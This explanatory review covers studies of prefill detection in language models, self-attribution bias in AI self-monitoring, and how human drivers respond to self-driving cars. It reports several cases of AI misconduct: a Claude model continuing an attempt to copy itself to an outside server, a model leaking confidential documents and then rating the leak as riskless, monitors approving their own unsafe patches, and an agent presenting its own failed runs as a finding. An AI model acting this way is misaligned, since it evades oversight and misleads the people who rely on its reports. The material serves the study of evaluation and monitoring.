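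To measure the effect of surprise, G. and Lindsey kept a context fixed, added a single token of higher or lower probability, and recorded how the entropy changed from $H$ to $H + \Delta H$. The result was roughly a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar in every condition. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat format, so in a chat the model becomes more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as it predicted. Entropy rose when the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that represents high surprise, and fell when they pushed it towards low surprise. Surprise is therefore a cause of the change in entropy.

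A model could respond to surprising text without representing who wrote it. G. and Lindsey also told Llama-3.1-70B to write as one character, such as a pirate, and then to process the text as another. Its entropy was higher when the characters differed than when they matched, even though the same model had written all the text. Entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and read as its ordinary assistant. The effect therefore seems to depend on how closely a text fits what the model would write at that moment, and that fit may not depend on who wrote the text.

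Inserted text can differ from what a model would have written in topic alone. A post-trained model asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting has usually settled on one before its first word. G. and Lindsey inserted the opening "Haggis is" after this request and after a request to describe haggis. The rest of the answer had higher entropy after the first request, where the opening conflicted with the model's own choice. They found the same effect in all eight subject areas they tried.

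### A separate mechanism for explicit reports

G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B does not use this signal when someone asks whether its answer contains a prefill. They had the model answer an open request, such as the one about a food, and then report whether the opening of its answer had been prefilled. After the answer was complete, they replaced the internal values the model had stored for the user's words with those from a specific request, such as the one about haggis, and left the answer unchanged.

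If the model had freely chosen another food, this swap could make it report a prefill that never happened, and the researchers produced such false reports in all eight subject areas. The swap could also hide a real prefill. In five areas, the model had correctly reported a prefill with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99. The swap lowered the probability to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model apparently compares the topic it would have chosen with the topic of the answer, and does so only when it has to report.

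The researchers then split the effect of the swap into a part along the internal directions for surprise and entropy, and the remainder. Only the remainder changed the verdict, and it reproduced the whole effect. So a tester who asks a model who wrote a prefill and gets the answer "me" can't conclude that the insertion left its behaviour unaffected. This fits the weak correlation between detection and resistance, though the evidence about mechanisms comes from older models and simple prompts. G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose transcripts mix their own words with large amounts of text from files and tools.

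### How recognition biases an evaluation

Suppose a model recognises a share $d$ of prefilled transcripts as foreign. It continues the misconduct with probability $c_1$ in those and $c_0$ in the rest, and it would also continue its own misconduct with probability $c_0$. The evaluation then reports

$$d\,c_1 + (1-d)\,c_0.$$

If $d$ is 0.88, $c_1$ is 0 and $c_0$ is 0.5, the reported rate is 6 percent, although the model would carry on with half of its own misconduct. The bias disappears if the model would disown its own misconduct just as readily and then stop. Because the controls for Claude Opus 4.5 are missing, its 88 percent is compatible with either a large bias or none.

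There is some reason to worry about $c_0$. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Anthropic, which develops Claude, that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself to an outside server once it believed it had begun one. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself. However, the experiment with serious questions suggests that a model can reject objectionable text while still taking it for its own, in which case the evaluation measures what it is supposed to.

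A misaligned model trying to cheat would find it harder to pass consistently, because it would have to tell real misconduct from planted misconduct, always object to the planted kind, and never accidentally object to its own. But recognizing planted text can bias a result even without a plan to cheat, because a model is less likely to follow text that doesn't fit.

Prefills can also make a model look worse than it is. They are a standard way to get past a model's refusals, so a harmful continuation may show only that the inserted text worked, not that the model would ever have started such a response itself. Even harmless edits can affect results. When a tester replaces one step of an agent's work to measure the effect of the change, the later steps reflect both the new step's content and its poor fit with the rest. G. and Lindsey similarly point out that, in training, a model prefilled with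 exemplary reasoning is in an unfamiliar state, so it may behave differently than it usually does.

### Remedies and newer models

The most direct remedy is to make insertions fit better, for example by imitating the model's own answers. This worked well for questions of taste, but it is harder for misconduct because a model that seldom misbehaves provides few examples to imitate. Testers should also read the raw requests sent to the model, not just the transcript on their screens, since this is how the hidden tags were found. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring detection and resistance before a model's release and reporting them separately. Testers also need untouched transcripts as controls, because otherwise a model that disowns everything gets a perfect detection score.

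For models newer than those in these experiments, the main public evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model. An investigating model could write turns in the tested model's name, and a judge scored "full-turn prefill susceptibility", meaning concerning behaviour after harmful turns of this kind. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 but less so than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In June, Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6, so newer models are not always harder to steer with a prefill.

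This score counts harmful continuations, not detections, so a model could improve on it either by using better judgement or by getting better at spotting insertions. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with replayed transcripts. It starts only a few investigations from real sessions, partly because one model's transcripts are "off-distribution" for a new model.

Independent testers will find it difficult to determine whether the newest Claude models notice text inserted in their name. Since Claude Opus 4.6, outside users have generally been unable to write the beginning of a turn for the model to complete. This restriction removes a powerful way of misusing the models, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the experiments with inserted reasoning and inserted openings. They can still insert complete earlier turns, the condition in which Claude Opus 4.5 detected the fewest prefills.

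## Language models that judge their own actions

Developers often let a model act and then ask the same model whether its action was correct or safe. A coding agent may write a patch (a proposed change to a program) and review it before anyone merges it, and an email assistant may rate the risk of a message it has just sent. Asking in the same conversation is simple and takes little extra computation, because the computer can reuse the calculations it has already made for the earlier text. Developers also don't need to prefill the model's turn, since the model wrote the text in it. However, the model may judge an action too leniently because it took the action itself.

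Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this danger in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when the prompt implies that the model took it.

### The same action in three places

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and varied attribution and origin separately. They changed the attribution by presenting the action in one of three formats:

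- In the baseline, the action appears in the user's turn of a new conversation, usually as a proposal with no stated author.
- In the previous-turn format, the action is in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and the rating in a single response.

They varied whether each action came from the model that rated it (on-policy) or from another source, such as a different model (off-policy).

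Two of the datasets involve code. For code correctness, the models wrote patches for real software issues from SWE-bench and rated the patches from 0 to 10. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, and ran each project's tests to find out which patches worked. For code risk, the researchers planted comments in the files that appeared to be a maintainer's request for something unsafe, such as an insecure shell command. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so a good monitor should have flagged all of them.

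Two more datasets involve using a computer. One has 200 prepared situations, half of them phishing or scam emails. The other is an office simulation in which an assistant under threat of replacement can forward confidential documents to outsiders. The researchers also used simpler essay and multiple-choice questions.

### More lenient and less accurate

Every model showed the bias in at least some settings. For code correctness, the researchers summarised the quality of the ratings with a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If someone picks one passing patch and one failing patch at random, the AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives the passing patch the higher rating $R$, with ties counting as half:

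$$\text{AUROC} = P(R_{\text{pass}} > R_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac12 P(R_{\text{pass}} = R_{\text{fail}})$$

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means it misranked about one pair in a hundred in the fresh conversation, and about eight and eleven in the other two formats.

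GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones. If the higher ratings reflected things an author knows about a patch that a stranger doesn't, GPT-5 should have become better at telling good patches from bad ones.

In one code-risk setting, monitors were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the format implied that they had written it. Every patch in this dataset was unsafe, so the figure measures leniency, not the ability to tell safe patches from unsafe ones.

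In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but at 0 when it had leaked them itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reported a milder average effect. Models rated clicking a phishing link 20 percent less risky after the researchers had forced them to click it than when they judged the click in isolation.

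Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before its rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Why position mattered more than a statement of authorship

The researchers also kept an insecure patch in the user's turn and either told the model that it had written the patch itself, told it that another model had, or didn't say who had. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the model had written the patch earlier in the same conversation.

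A likely reason is that the statement only gives the model a fact about text in someone else's turn. When the patch is in its own turn, the model has already proposed it earlier in the conversation, so calling it dangerous would contradict its own action. Khullar and colleagues compare this to commitment bias, in which people keep investing in a failing project because they started it. They suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may distort their judgement in this way, but leave the mechanism to future work.

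Position alone was often not enough to produce the bias either. When the researchers put another model's patch in the rating model's turn, the bias usually shrank and often disappeared. This counts against a simple version of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model takes any patch in its own turn as evidence that a competent author chose it. Such a model should be as lenient towards a planted patch as towards its own. The model seems to respond to something about text it wrote itself. One possible cue is the model's lower entropy on such text, though G. and Lindsey's experiments did not involve ratings.

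A reader of the post *Self-attribution bias* asked how much of the effect comes from the process that led up to the action. The bias persisted when the researchers deleted the model's reasoning before asking for a rating, so the bias doesn't require that reasoning to be visible.

However, explicit labels can sometimes bias a model's judgments. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The models then judged these selections. For each judge, the researchers paired one of its own selections with one from another model that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. They then labelled each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model",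 sometimes falsely.

The label "your own" raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the other label. The true source made no detectable difference, partly because the researchers had matched the pairs on their earlier scores. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

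These results conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 is about 7 percent of the range from 1 to 7, while half a point is 5 percent of the range from 0 to 10, so stating who the author is has at most a modest effect in both studies. Judging originality is also more subjective than judging whether a shell command is secure. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

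*The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which two coding agents graded 25 Python snippets, randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code attributed to its own company, and Claude gave better grades to code labelled as human-written.

### Why tests on fixed examples overstate a monitor's quality

Before using a monitor, developers usually test it on a fixed set of actions produced by people or other models. This is convenient because developers know the right answers and can compare monitors on the same cases. But once deployed, the monitor may judge actions it has just taken itself, where the bias is strongest.

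Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh conversation. That comparison involves two different monitors, but the researchers also had each model rate every model's patches, and ratings were inflated mainly when a model rated its own.

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 100 bad patches and 100 good ones from another model. The second column of the table shows the monitor's ratings of the bad patches. The monitor rates every good patch 6 or higher, so the AUROC is 1. The developer requires a person to review any patch rated 4 or lower, which catches 95 of the 100 bad patches and stops none of the good ones.

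After deployment, when the monitor rates its own patches in a follow-up question, it rates each bad patch two points higher. Its ratings of good patches stay the same.

| Rating | Another model's bad patches | The monitor's own bad patches | Good patches, either source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | 95 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 or higher | 0 | 0 | 70 |

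The same threshold now catches only 50 bad patches and misses 50, up from 5. But the AUROC falls only to 0.98, because the monitor still ranks most bad patches below most good ones. So AUROC can drop only slightly even when a threshold chosen on other data misses many more bad patches.

A developer who tested the monitor on its own patches could raise the threshold to 6. The monitor would then catch 95 bad patches again, but it would also flag 10 good ones for review. In this example, most of the drop in performance comes from choosing the threshold on the wrong data. With GPT-5's actual AUROC of 0.89, the developer would have to accept more false alarms or more misses at any threshold.

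Tests on fixed examples sometimes detect the bias, but they can also get its direction wrong. In the 200 prepared computer-use situations, which no tested model had produced, the models rated some actions as less risky when the format presented them as their own. With essays from other sources, the average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B, and seven of the ten models were harsher.

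Khullar and colleagues used short tasks with simple prompts. They left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, and they could not test many severe misdeeds that models had committed of their own accord. The size of the effect in an agent that has been working for hours is therefore uncertain.

### Preferring one's own text to someone else's

Self-attribution bias is a difference in how a model judges the same action depending on whether it is presented as the model's own or someone else's. It is easy to confuse with self-preference, which is a model's tendency to favour its own text over a different text by someone else. Self-preference can have a harmless explanation, because the model's text may be better. If independent experts would choose a model's summaries over a rival's 60 percent of the time, a fair judge should do so too.

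In the best-known early study, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4 and two weaker models score summaries of articles and identify their own. GPT-4 was the best at recognising its own work, and models with better recognition also showed stronger self-preference. This is only a correlation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may write in a certain style because it rates that style highly, as a person might imitate an admired author. It would then prefer text in that style no matter who wrote it.

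Familiar wording explains part of a model's preference for its own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri measured familiarity by perplexity in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). Perplexity is $e^{\bar S}$, where $\bar S$ is the average surprise per token, so it is low when the text is predictable to the model. Judges tended to favour the text with lower perplexity whether or not they had written it, and their own text usually had lower perplexity.

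Familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with others of similar perplexity, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour their own outputs. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for medical ones. For programming, it rose to 1.88 on outputs the judge recognised as its own.

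Better controls often shrink models' measured preference for their own work. When Chae and colleagues removed the labels from the story selections, seven of the ten judges still gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but almost every other judge also ranked them near the top. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They also excluded two judges because at least 81 percent of their ratings on every criterion fell on two adjacent scores. After these changes, the average preference fell to 0.003 points. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the source 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing. If familiarity had a strong effect on its own, the judges should have favoured their characteristic choices.

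In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) likewise found little or no bias when four models revised text to meet instructions that a computer could check. Where bias does exist, greater ability doesn't reliably remove it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased, and sometimes more so.

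The harmless explanation doesn't fit a recent case in which people judged the quality independently. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this preference might keep its own draft when a colleague offers a better one.

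*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an October report on the same set of tasks, describes a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 that was crammed with information, while Epoch's designer had produced a clean and simple one. A model that considers crowded charts informative would both make them and prefer them. Preferring the worse work is a real error, but it could come from poor taste rather than favouritism. To find out, testers could ask the models to compare the designer's chart with one by another person that is as crowded as the model's.

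### Failing to correct one's own errors

A model can also leave a mistake in its own work that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. In the simplest case, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the error was "The answer is 3." The model explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its reply without correcting the error when it was in the model's own turn.

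Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}.$$

For example, if a model recovers from 80 percent of errors in the user's message and 28 percent of the same errors in its own turn, the blind spot is 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

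The models were able to correct many of these errors but didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, because ordinary example answers rarely show a writer changing course, while those used to train reasoning models often do. Further training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76 percent.

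The comparison changes the error's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. An error in a user's message comes just before the model starts a new reply, where a correction is almost expected, while an error in the model's own turn comes where the model may already be finishing. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and limits the conclusion to conversational role. The errors were also planted, so the 64.5 percent figure measures how models treat mistakes that someone else wrote into their turns.

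Tsui tested whether models could catch mistakes they had made and left uncorrected when the same mistakes came from a user. They caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, and may not have known enough to catch the others. This agrees with an earlier survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), which concluded that self-correction works in tasks with reliable outside feedback, but found many negative results without it. For instance, a failed software test gives a model new information that rereading the code may not.

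Models can also misread their own mistakes as discoveries. In one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of its runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

### Judging in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and the transcript into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This is easy to do, and GPT-5's baseline AUROC of 0.99 suggests that it can remove most of the problem even when the same model acts and judges. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) similarly argues for reviewing work in a separate session from the one that produced it, partly because the work then arrives as outside input. That should avoid Tsui's blind spot, though the paper did not measure it directly.

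A fresh context costs more because the model has to process the transcript again. Leaving out most of the transcript saves money but may hide why an action was wrong. For example, forwarding a document may look routine to a judge that wasn't given the message marking it as confidential. The developer should also leave out statements such as "you wrote this", given Chae and colleagues' results.

The new conversation changes who the action is attributed to, but the same model produced it and is judging it. The model has the same knowledge in both conversations, so if it used an insecure function out of ignorance, it will probably miss the problem in review. It may also prefer familiar wording or recognise its own style. A model that deliberately protected its own actions could use that recognition to approve them, even in a new conversation.

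Using a different model as the judge helps with some of the problems that arise when a model judges its own actions, but another model from the same developer may be too similar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them. A developer who switches to an unrelated judge should still test it on new actions by the agent it will monitor, since a threshold that suits one agent's mistakes may not suit another's.

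## Self-driving cars among human drivers

On a public road, strangers can often tell that a car is driving itself, because many self-driving cars carry conspicuous sensors and some have nobody at the wheel. If other drivers treat such a car differently from a human-driven car that moves in the same way, the road is not causally neutral. Encounters between human drivers and self-driving cars are now common. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) cites a figure of 400,000 trips a week for Waymo alone.

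### Where developers assume neutrality

Developers who train a driving model on human driving rely on other drivers responding to the automated car as they would to a person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) note in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* that drivers joining a crowded highway have to edge into the lane so that the traffic there slows down and lets them in. A model trained on recordings of people will learn that this works, but the recordings show how drivers responded to a person. If drivers slow down less readily for an automated car, the manoeuvre is riskier than it looks in the data. If they slow down more readily, the model will wait longer than it needs to.

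Testing also relies on neutrality. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes two kinds of simulated traffic. In the simpler kind, the other cars retrace recorded human trajectories whatever the automated car does. In the other, they follow a model of a human driver and react to the automated car's movements. This is more realistic, but a model fitted to traffic among people will react to an automated car as people react to each other. Scarì and colleagues add that the simple models in common use are already known to misrepresent human drivers.

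### Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (May 2026) reported evidence that drivers treat Waymo's cars differently from human-driven ones. They studied cut-ins, in which a driver moves from the next lane into the space ahead of another car. They used nine-second recordings published by Waymo, whose cars have sensors that also track the traffic around them. Within the same recordings, they compared cut-ins in front of the Waymo car with cut-ins in front of human-driven cars up to 75 metres away. In 25,906 recordings, they found 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars.

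Cars cutting in left a median gap of 7.58 m in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 m in front of human-driven cars. Each gap is the distance from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the car behind, at the moment the first car crossed into the lane. The two sets of gaps overlap a lot. For one cut-in of each kind picked at random, the gap in front of the Waymo car is shorter only about 57 percent of the time.

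Drivers also cut in at higher speeds in front of the Waymo car, with a median of 52 km/h compared with 38 km/h. Alhuraish and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The medians were 7.51 m and 9.25 m, so speed explains little of the difference.

The shortest gaps point the other way:

| Gap at entry | Before the Waymo car | Before human-driven cars |
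|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Gaps under 5 m are not more common in front of the automated car, as they should be if drivers were simply more willing to cut in close to it. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo car brakes so reliably that such short gaps seldom last. Another possibility is that human drivers in dense traffic leave so little room that anyone who cuts in front of them has to do so within 5 m.

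The exact figures need some caution because parts of the paper are inconsistent. When drivers cut in front of the Waymo car, the median of the smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 m, which is more than the median distance at the start of the same lane change. The paper also treats a larger speed difference as a sign that drivers close in on the Waymo car faster. But it defines the difference as positive when the car cutting in is faster than the car behind it, which means the gap is growing. A short gap is much less dangerous when it is growing than when it is shrinking.

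### Recognition, driving style or space

As with the travel agency's lost clients, the shorter gaps don't necessarily mean that people recognise the Waymo car and treat it differently. Drivers might cut in just as close in front of a person who drove as cautiously. Or the car might leave more space ahead of it, which would change who cuts in and when. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the extra space from that of the drivers' intentions with their data.

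Two earlier studies of people driving behind Waymo cars give reason for caution about such data. Both used the same Waymo dataset, but one found that people follow automated cars at shorter time gaps than human-driven ones, and the other found that they leave longer gaps (reviewed in Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025, *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*).

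An experimenter can isolate the effect of recognizing a self-driving car by changing how a car looks while keeping the way it drives the same. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) did this on a quiet road in the Netherlands, in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*. A professional driver drove the same Toyota Prius in every run. To make the car look self-driving in some runs, they fitted a fake laser sensor to the roof and added a sticker saying "Self-driving", and the driver held the wheel low so that his hands were hard to see.

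Eighteen men took part, each driving his own car. As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, each waited at the roadside and lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have merged in front of it. The gap at that moment was his critical gap, the shortest he would accept. When the Prius looked automated, the participants accepted significantly shorter gaps and also pulled in closer after overtaking it. But its appearance had no consistent effect on how closely they followed it, and half of them kept a longer distance when it looked automated. Soni and colleagues suggest that a driver who merges in front relies on the car behind to keep a safe distance, whereas a driver who follows controls the distance himself.

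Before the last three runs with the "automated" car, some participants read that it "tends to avoid risks by driving very safely". Their average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds. Others read that the car could not always detect its surroundings, and their average barely changed, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds. Practice may have contributed to the fall, since participants always read the descriptions late in the experiment.

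*In the driver's mind* (2024) suggests that what people have heard about automated cars may explain the conflicting results in this field. Two studies that described the cars' behaviour to participants found that they accepted shorter gaps, while three that gave no description found no significant difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because Soni and colleagues' participants accepted shorter gaps before they read either description. However, the researchers had shown them pictures of both versions of the Prius, so they knew that the label mattered to the experiment. They also only had to lower a hand, which is much safer than pulling out.

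Driving style also has its own effect. In a field test by Rahmati and colleagues, which Reddy, Raju and colleagues summarise, the automated and human-driven cars looked the same, but the automated one changed speed more smoothly, and people followed it more closely. That result is compatible with causal neutrality. Many studies, however, change the label and the style together. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, for example, participants knew which cars were automated, and all of those cars drove defensively.

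### When the label and the style vary separately

In *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) used a driving simulator to vary how automated cars drove and whether people could recognise them. Their 95 participants drove along a motorway and a regional road, where half of the other traffic was automated, and then had to join a main road at three junctions. The automated cars drove defensively for some participants and aggressively for others. Each participant met them both in a recognisable colour and disguised as ordinary cars. At the junctions, the researchers drew the gaps between cars at random from the same range for every type of car, so a recognisable automated car differed from the cars around it only in colour.

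The table shows the average critical gaps for merging in front of a car. Traffic with only human-driven cars gave 6.43 seconds.

| Style of the automated cars | Recognisable | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 6.15 s | 6.53 s |
| Aggressive | 6.86 s | 6.31 s |

Making the self-driving cars recognisable shortened the critical gap by 0.38 seconds when they drove defensively and lengthened it by 0.55 seconds when they drove aggressively. Averaged over both styles, the difference was less than 0.1 seconds, so someone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that human drivers don't care whether a car is self-driving.

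Drivers may be using the label to apply what they have learned about automated cars to the one in front of them. This still violates neutrality, since they respond differently to the same gap in front of the same car depending on its colour. But their response would then change if the cars started to drive differently, so it wouldn't be a fixed attitude towards machines.

The details of the experiment don't fit this interpretation perfectly. Even the "aggressive" cars kept to the speed limit and followed at 1.5 seconds, a gap at least as long as any simulated human driver's. Participants who had learned this had little reason to be warier of them than of people. The researchers also tested the differences between driving styles, but not between recognisable and disguised cars. The difference between the two styles was clear when the cars were recognisable and barely significant when they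 were disguised.

*Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Reddy, 2025) draws on this experiment and the Dutch field test, and concludes that drivers tend to imitate automated cars they don't recognise. When they do recognise one, their response depends on how much they trust it. An earlier field test with ten drivers in China, summarised by Soni and colleagues, supports the second point. Drivers who believed in the technology followed an automated car more closely than a human-driven one, sceptics kept further away, and neutral drivers made no distinction. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, over 90 percent of participants in a simulator changed their behaviour, but in different ways. An average change close to zero is therefore weak evidence that automated cars don't affect how people on a road drive.

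### Bullying a car that always backs off

Cooper and colleagues tested what happens when people discover that an automated car will always give way. In their online game, a participant's car and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to get across. If they drove onto the bridge out of turn, which the researchers called bullying, the self-driving car reversed to avoid a collision.

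About 15 percent of participants never bullied the car. All 16 people in the control group who bullied it did so more than once. In the control group, 32 percent described their own driving as fair, while 91 percent said the car's driving was fair. One participant explained that the other car was "completely submissive".

A second group faced a car that retaliated. After a round in which the participant forced it back, the car honked and crept across the bridge, blocking their way for 18 seconds. In this group, 14 of the 31 people who bullied the car stopped after the first time.

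The experiment had no human opponents, so it shows how people respond to a car that always backs off, not to automation as such. They might well bully a human driver who always reversed. Participants also met the same car for 20 rounds, whereas drivers on real roads seldom meet the same stranger twice. But if automated cars are recognisable and share the same software, drivers can apply what they learn from one to the next, which could make this response spread.

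Broaddus and colleagues varied an automated car's behaviour in a more realistic setting. Fifty people drove through crossroads in virtual reality and met a car that never yielded, one that always yielded, or one whose controller had learned from encounters between human drivers. According to the paper's trial counts, participants crossed first in 5 percent of the trials with the first car, 76 percent with the second and 58 percent with the third. If two people had met in balanced positions, each would have gone first about half the time. The third car may have been more timid than the people it had learned from, or participants may have pushed ahead more because they were facing an automated car. A developer would need to know which, because better imitation would fix only the car's timidity.

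### Marking automated cars

Road users often say they want to know when a car is automated. Most of the 37 cyclists in *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) did, and they suggested signs, markings or special vehicle designs. Their reasons included predicting what the car would do and establishing who was accountable after an accident. Exterior lights that come on only during automated driving would be more informative, since a human may drive the same car at other times.

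Marking a car as automated deliberately reveals to other drivers that no human is driving it, and there is little direct evidence of how this affects them. In a motorway simulation by Fuest and colleagues, which Soni and colleagues mention, marking automated cars changed neither people's driving nor their impressions. Stange and colleagues ran another simulator study, in which automated cars had external displays. As the share of automated cars rose, people drove more slowly and more often followed an automated car with a gap of less than a second. But the automated cars drove more slowly than the human traffic, and there were more of them to follow, so the displays may not have caused either change. Reddy lists the influence of such displays on human drivers as a question for future research.

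Even without a marking that identifies a car as self-driving, drivers could treat it differently if they recognised its sensors or empty seat. Leaving the marking off would also deprive cyclists of information they have good reason to want.

### What would have happened without the takeover

When a company tests a self-driving car, a trained operator usually sits at the wheel and takes over if a collision seems likely. This override makes the road safer but hides what the car would have done on its own. If the operator brakes for a cyclist, nobody learns whether the software would have braked in time.

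The effect of overrides on what a reinforcement learner learns is a separate problem. Here the difficulty is evaluation, because a record of actual collisions gives the car credit for the operator's skill. Developers therefore simulate the missing outcome. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019:

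1. They give the software the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover, and simulate what it would have done in the next few seconds.
2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it does, they replace the other road user's recorded movements with those of a model, which brakes or swerves after a certain response time. They then check again for contact.

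The third step is necessary because the recording shows how others responded to the operator. In the paper's example, an automated car slows down for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind doesn't need to brake. If the simulation let the automated car keep slowing but replayed this driver's recorded path, the two would collide, although a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

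So the second step assumes that other people would have done the same whatever the car did, and the third assumes that they would have responded like the drivers in Waymo's model. Waymo calibrated the model on recordings of collisions and near-collisions involving human drivers. In the model, people react when something violates their expectations. But a driver's expectations may depend on what kind of car is ahead. Someone behind a robotaxi might watch it closely and react early, or might not expect it to slow down for a pedestrian standing still.

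A small change in response time can decide whether two cars collide. Suppose they are travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the first brakes to a stop. If the second brakes equally hard after 1.2 seconds, it closes 18 metres of the gap and stops 2 metres short. If it brakes after 1.4 seconds, it would need 21 metres, so it hits the first car. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that response times vary between people, but for simplicity their published results use a single response for each situation.

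These assumptions matter because collisions are rare. Only 29 takeovers, less than 0.1 percent of the total, led to simulated contact, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers. If the modelled drivers wrongly avoided a collision in one takeover per thousand, the correct number of contacts would be more than twice as high. The simulated count could also be too high, if real drivers are more careful around automated cars than the modelled drivers were.

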